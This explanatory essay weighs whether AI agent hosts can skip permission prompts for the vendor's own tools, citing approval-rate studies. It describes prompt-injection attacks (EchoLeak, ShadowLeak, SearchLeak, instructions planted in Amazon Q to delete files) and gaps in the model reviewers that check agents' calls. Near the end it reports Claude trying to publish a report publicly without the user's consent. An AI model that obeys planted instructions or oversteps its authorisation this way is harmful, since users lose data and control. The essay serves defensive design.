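Claude Code's rules have a similar asymmetry. A user can forbid all MCP tools with one line, but a rule to allow them all has no effect, because an allow rule has to name a particular server. An organisation can also require approval for a tool from one of its connectors, and the user then has to approve every call to it, even if they have turned prompts off.

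VS Code groups tools by the server or extension they come from and lets a user trust everything from one source at once, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. For a mail server, that could mean approving `search` and `send` together.

### The case for trusting the vendor's tools

The user already has to trust the agent's vendor, whose software displays the prompts and carries out the calls, just as a phone user has to trust the phone maker that supplies the installer. If the vendor also provides the user's mail service, it stores the mail too, so the prompt "Do you trust this company's tool?" protects the user from very little.

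An agent also has more reason to believe its vendor's tool descriptions than a stranger's. If Anthropic labels a built-in tool read-only and the tool deletes files, that is a mistake in Anthropic's own product, and Anthropic has a strong reason to fix it.

A vendor can often fix a flaw in its own tool quickly. When researchers found a serious flaw in Microsoft's assistant in 2025, Microsoft corrected it on its own servers and told Fortune (2025) that customers did not have to do anything. Phone makers could not do this when their platform keys leaked, because each phone needed an update.

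The other main argument is that fewer prompts save users' attention, which is also a reason Android shows fewer dialogs. If the host stops asking about the vendor's harmless tools, users will probably examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

### How often people simply approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

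A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it was about the prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

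The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This gives some support to the argument about attention. But even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six, so removing the pointless prompts would not be enough to make the remaining ones reliable.

The result may exaggerate the problem, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the testers would have to be far less careful than ordinary users to account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

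People seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work. A plan describes something they have an opinion about, whereas a shell command may be hard to understand even when they read it. A prompt that shows a message and its recipient is perhaps closer to a plan, though Anthropic's figures don't cover that case.

### EchoLeak: a genuine assistant and a stranger's email

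Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot, later named EchoLeak. An outsider with no access to Copilot could exploit the flaw to steal the company's data just by sending an employee an email.

The email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions. It then put confidential information into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send that information to the attacker. As *EchoLeak* (2025) explains, the employee did not have to click on anything. The researchers got past several of Microsoft's defences, including restrictions on outside links and a program meant to detect planted instructions.

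Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation either. So EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, but against a product that companies were using.

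Microsoft wrote Copilot, ran it on its own servers and deliberately gave it access to the employee's data, so a check of who made it would have passed at every stage of the attack. Copilot still became a confused deputy, like the preinstalled apps that carried out other apps' requests.

An ordinary approval prompt might not have helped either. The employee had asked a question, and Copilot was meant to read the mail to answer it. The data then left while the software was displaying the answer, without Copilot calling a mail tool's `send` function, so a host that shows a prompt only before such calls would not have shown one.

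The same kind of attack works when different companies make the agent and the mail service. In ShadowLeak, researchers hid instructions in an email to a Gmail user who had connected the account to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. In all their repeated tests, the agent found sensitive information in the inbox and sent it to the researchers' website. Because the data was sent from the servers running the agent, a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen it.

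Microsoft dealt with another case in 2026, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's Enterprise Search that the security firm Varonis found and called SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files if the user clicked a single link. The trusted name helped the attacker, because the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address and filters that look for suspicious sites were unlikely to stop it.

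Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that similar flaws had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is at risk even if one reputable company made every part.

Coding agents have the same weakness, and the risk is greater when they can run commands. GitHub warns in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* that planted text can, without the user's explicit consent, expose confidential files and access tokens or get the agent to run code.

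### Amazon Q: an official release with an outsider's text

In July 2025 an outsider got instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code, telling the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the intruder changed the extension's public source code using an access token that had too many permissions. Amazon's own release process then included the change in version 1.84.0 and distributed it to users.

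Amazon said a mistake in the added code kept it from running, so no customer's systems were affected. Users were lucky, because Amazon's release process had not stopped the text from reaching them. Amazon withdrew the version and published a clean one, 1.85.0.

A signature on version 1.84.0 would have been valid, because Amazon built and published it. As with the tablet updates that carried Keenadu, the signer approved a file without knowing everything in it.

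A few sentences of English added to a tool's instructions can be enough to compromise an agent, without any added code. A scanner that looks for malicious code may not recognise them.

A vendor can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each change before release. A host could also wait a few days before installing new versions, which gives others time to notice a problem. But waiting delays security fixes, and it only helps if someone else installs the bad version first.

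### Four questions about a call

The two cases failed in different places, so the table lists four separate questions about what a host needs to check before it lets a call run, with answers for both cases.

| Question | Can a signature answer it? | EchoLeak | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tool? | Partly, because it identifies who signed it | Microsoft | Amazon, apart from the added text |
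| Is this the version they released? | Yes, if the key is still secret | Yes | Yes, but Amazon had not meant to release that text |
| Who controls what it reads? | No | Anyone who could email the employee | The outsider, through text in the release itself |
| What can the call do? | No | Read mail and files, and let data out | Delete files and cloud resources |

A signature is good evidence that nobody has altered the tool, but weaker evidence of who wrote it. The same is true on Android, where phone makers signed copies of an updater that Adups wrote.

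Many agent tools run on a server, so the user's computer has no file to check. The host can verify that it has reached the vendor's server, but the vendor can change the software there at any time. An MCP server's list of tools may also change after the user installs the server, so the user's approval may cover tools that didn't exist when they gave it.

A tool's signature doesn't show whether the content it returns can be trusted, because that content changes with every call. The same signed mail tool may return a note from the user's sister on one call and an attacker's email on another. VS Code accounts for this by letting users approve contact with a website separately from the content that comes back, so text from a site does not enter the conversation automatically, even if the site is on the user's list of trusted domains. But this two-step approval works only in an older way of running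 agents, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027.

The effects of a tool call depend partly on the agent's other tools. The Model Context Protocol blog gives `search_emails` as an example of a tool that is neither safe nor dangerous in itself. If the agent has no way to send anything out, an attacker's email can at worst mislead it. If the same session includes a tool for running code, the attacker may be able to use the email to steal the whole inbox.

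### A mail tool beside a calculator

Suppose the company that makes an assistant also provides the user's mail service. The company's mail tool has functions to search, draft, send and delete mail. The user has also installed a calculator from a developer they have never heard of. The user asks, "How much have I paid the plumber this year?"

The assistant first searches the user's mail for invoices. The company already stores the messages and the user has asked about them, so approving a permission prompt would only confirm that the user trusts the company with its own mail service. Knowing that the company made the tool is enough for the host to skip the prompt. But anyone can send the user an email, so the host should treat the results as text from strangers and be stricter about what the assistant does next.

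An agent can also skip the permission prompt when a tool from its own vendor writes a draft, because the text stays in the user's account and the user can read or discard it before anything happens. EchoLeak suggests that this should apply only if opening the draft does not automatically contact an outside address.

An agent should ask the user before sending a message, even if its own vendor made the tool. A sent message can't be reliably taken back, and it may carry private data to someone the user has never dealt with. If a supposed invoice from the plumber contains hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements, the vendor's mail tool will forward them just as any other mail tool would. The prompt should show the full message, the attachments and the recipient's real address.

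One reasonable exception is when the user has already approved the exact message, for example by typing "Send Ana the words 'running late'". Asking again then adds little. The host should check this against the user's own instruction, not the assistant's account of it. It also has to be sure which Ana the user means, since an attacker could have supplied an address for her in an email.

Whether a deletion needs the user's approval depends on whether the user can undo it. Moving one message to the bin for 30 days doesn't need approval. The vendor's name matters here because it gives the host a reason to believe the description "moves to the bin", which might be false if it came from an unknown developer. Permanent deletion needs approval even when the vendor made the tool, and so does moving hundreds of messages at once. An attacker could also get the assistant to bin a single fraud warning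 from the user's bank, so the assistant should report each message it removes.

If the calculator runs on the user's computer without network access, accepts only numbers and returns only a number, it can't steal the invoices or pass an instruction to the assistant. It then needs no prompt, even though its author is unknown. MCP lets a developer declare the format of a tool's results, and the host can check the results against that format. The host would have to enforce the limits on files and network access itself.

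The decision is different if the calculator runs on its developer's server and accepts any text. After the assistant has read the user's mail, a call meant to request a calculation could send a message's contents to a stranger.

| Call | Does the vendor's name remove the prompt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Yes | The vendor already has the mail, but the results remain untrusted |
| Save a draft | Yes | Nothing leaves the account, and the user can discard it |
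| Send a message | No | The user can't undo it, and it can carry private data out |
| Move one message to the bin | Yes | The user can restore it, and the vendor's description is credible |
| Delete permanently or in bulk | No | A mistake or an attack could cause a lasting loss |
| Calculate, in a sandbox | It isn't needed | The host limits what the tool can receive, return and reach |
| Calculate, on a stranger's server | Not applicable | The call can send data to the developer, so the host should ask |

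These decisions suggest that a host should use the vendor's identity to skip a prompt only when the prompt's sole purpose is to find out whether the user trusts the vendor. If the call can send data to someone else or do something the user can't undo, the host also needs to find out whether the user wants that result, which it can't infer from the vendor's name. Text that a tool returns should get only as much trust as the person who wrote it.

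### Objections

The rule requires a check before an agent sends mail, but a person doesn't always have to do it. This is useful because people approve almost everything. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a model reviews the agent's calls. It sees those calls and the user's messages, but not the text that tools return, so an attacker can't use an email to address it directly.

This has its own drawback, because the reviewing model often can't trace where the agent got a detail such as a recipient's address. If the user says "reply to the plumber", the address has to come from a search result, and a false one may look just as plausible. Anthropic also found that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.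 For an unfamiliar recipient, it makes sense to use both an automatic check and a clear prompt.

Developers of autonomous agents may object that the rule brings back too many interruptions. Nearly every useful session includes some text from outside, so the rule would almost always apply. The MCP blog says these developers see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes. They are largely right about coding agents that can work without the network, because a sandbox can block the dangerous calls. But a mail assistant is much less useful if it can't contact anyone, so a sandbox can't solve the problem in the same way.

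The rule might also give the vendor's tools an unfair advantage, much as Gemini has had on Android. If the vendor's own mail search runs without a prompt while a competitor's requires one each time, users may choose the vendor's just to avoid the prompts. But the vendor's search skipped the prompt because the company already stored the mail. An outside mail provider also stores its users' mail, so once the user has agreed to let the assistant read that account, the host can skip the prompt for that provider's search tool too, provided it can verify whose server it is using.

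The strongest objection is that prompt injection may be becoming less of a problem. If agents stop following strangers' instructions, it matters less who writes the text they read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without the extra safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%.

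Those results don't yet apply to agents in general. In the same tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, and 19.03% succeeded when it had full access and no review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could adapt them to the newer models might succeed more often.

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped the attempt. Anthropic made both the agent and the check, and there was no hostile text, but the user hadn't agreed to make the report public.
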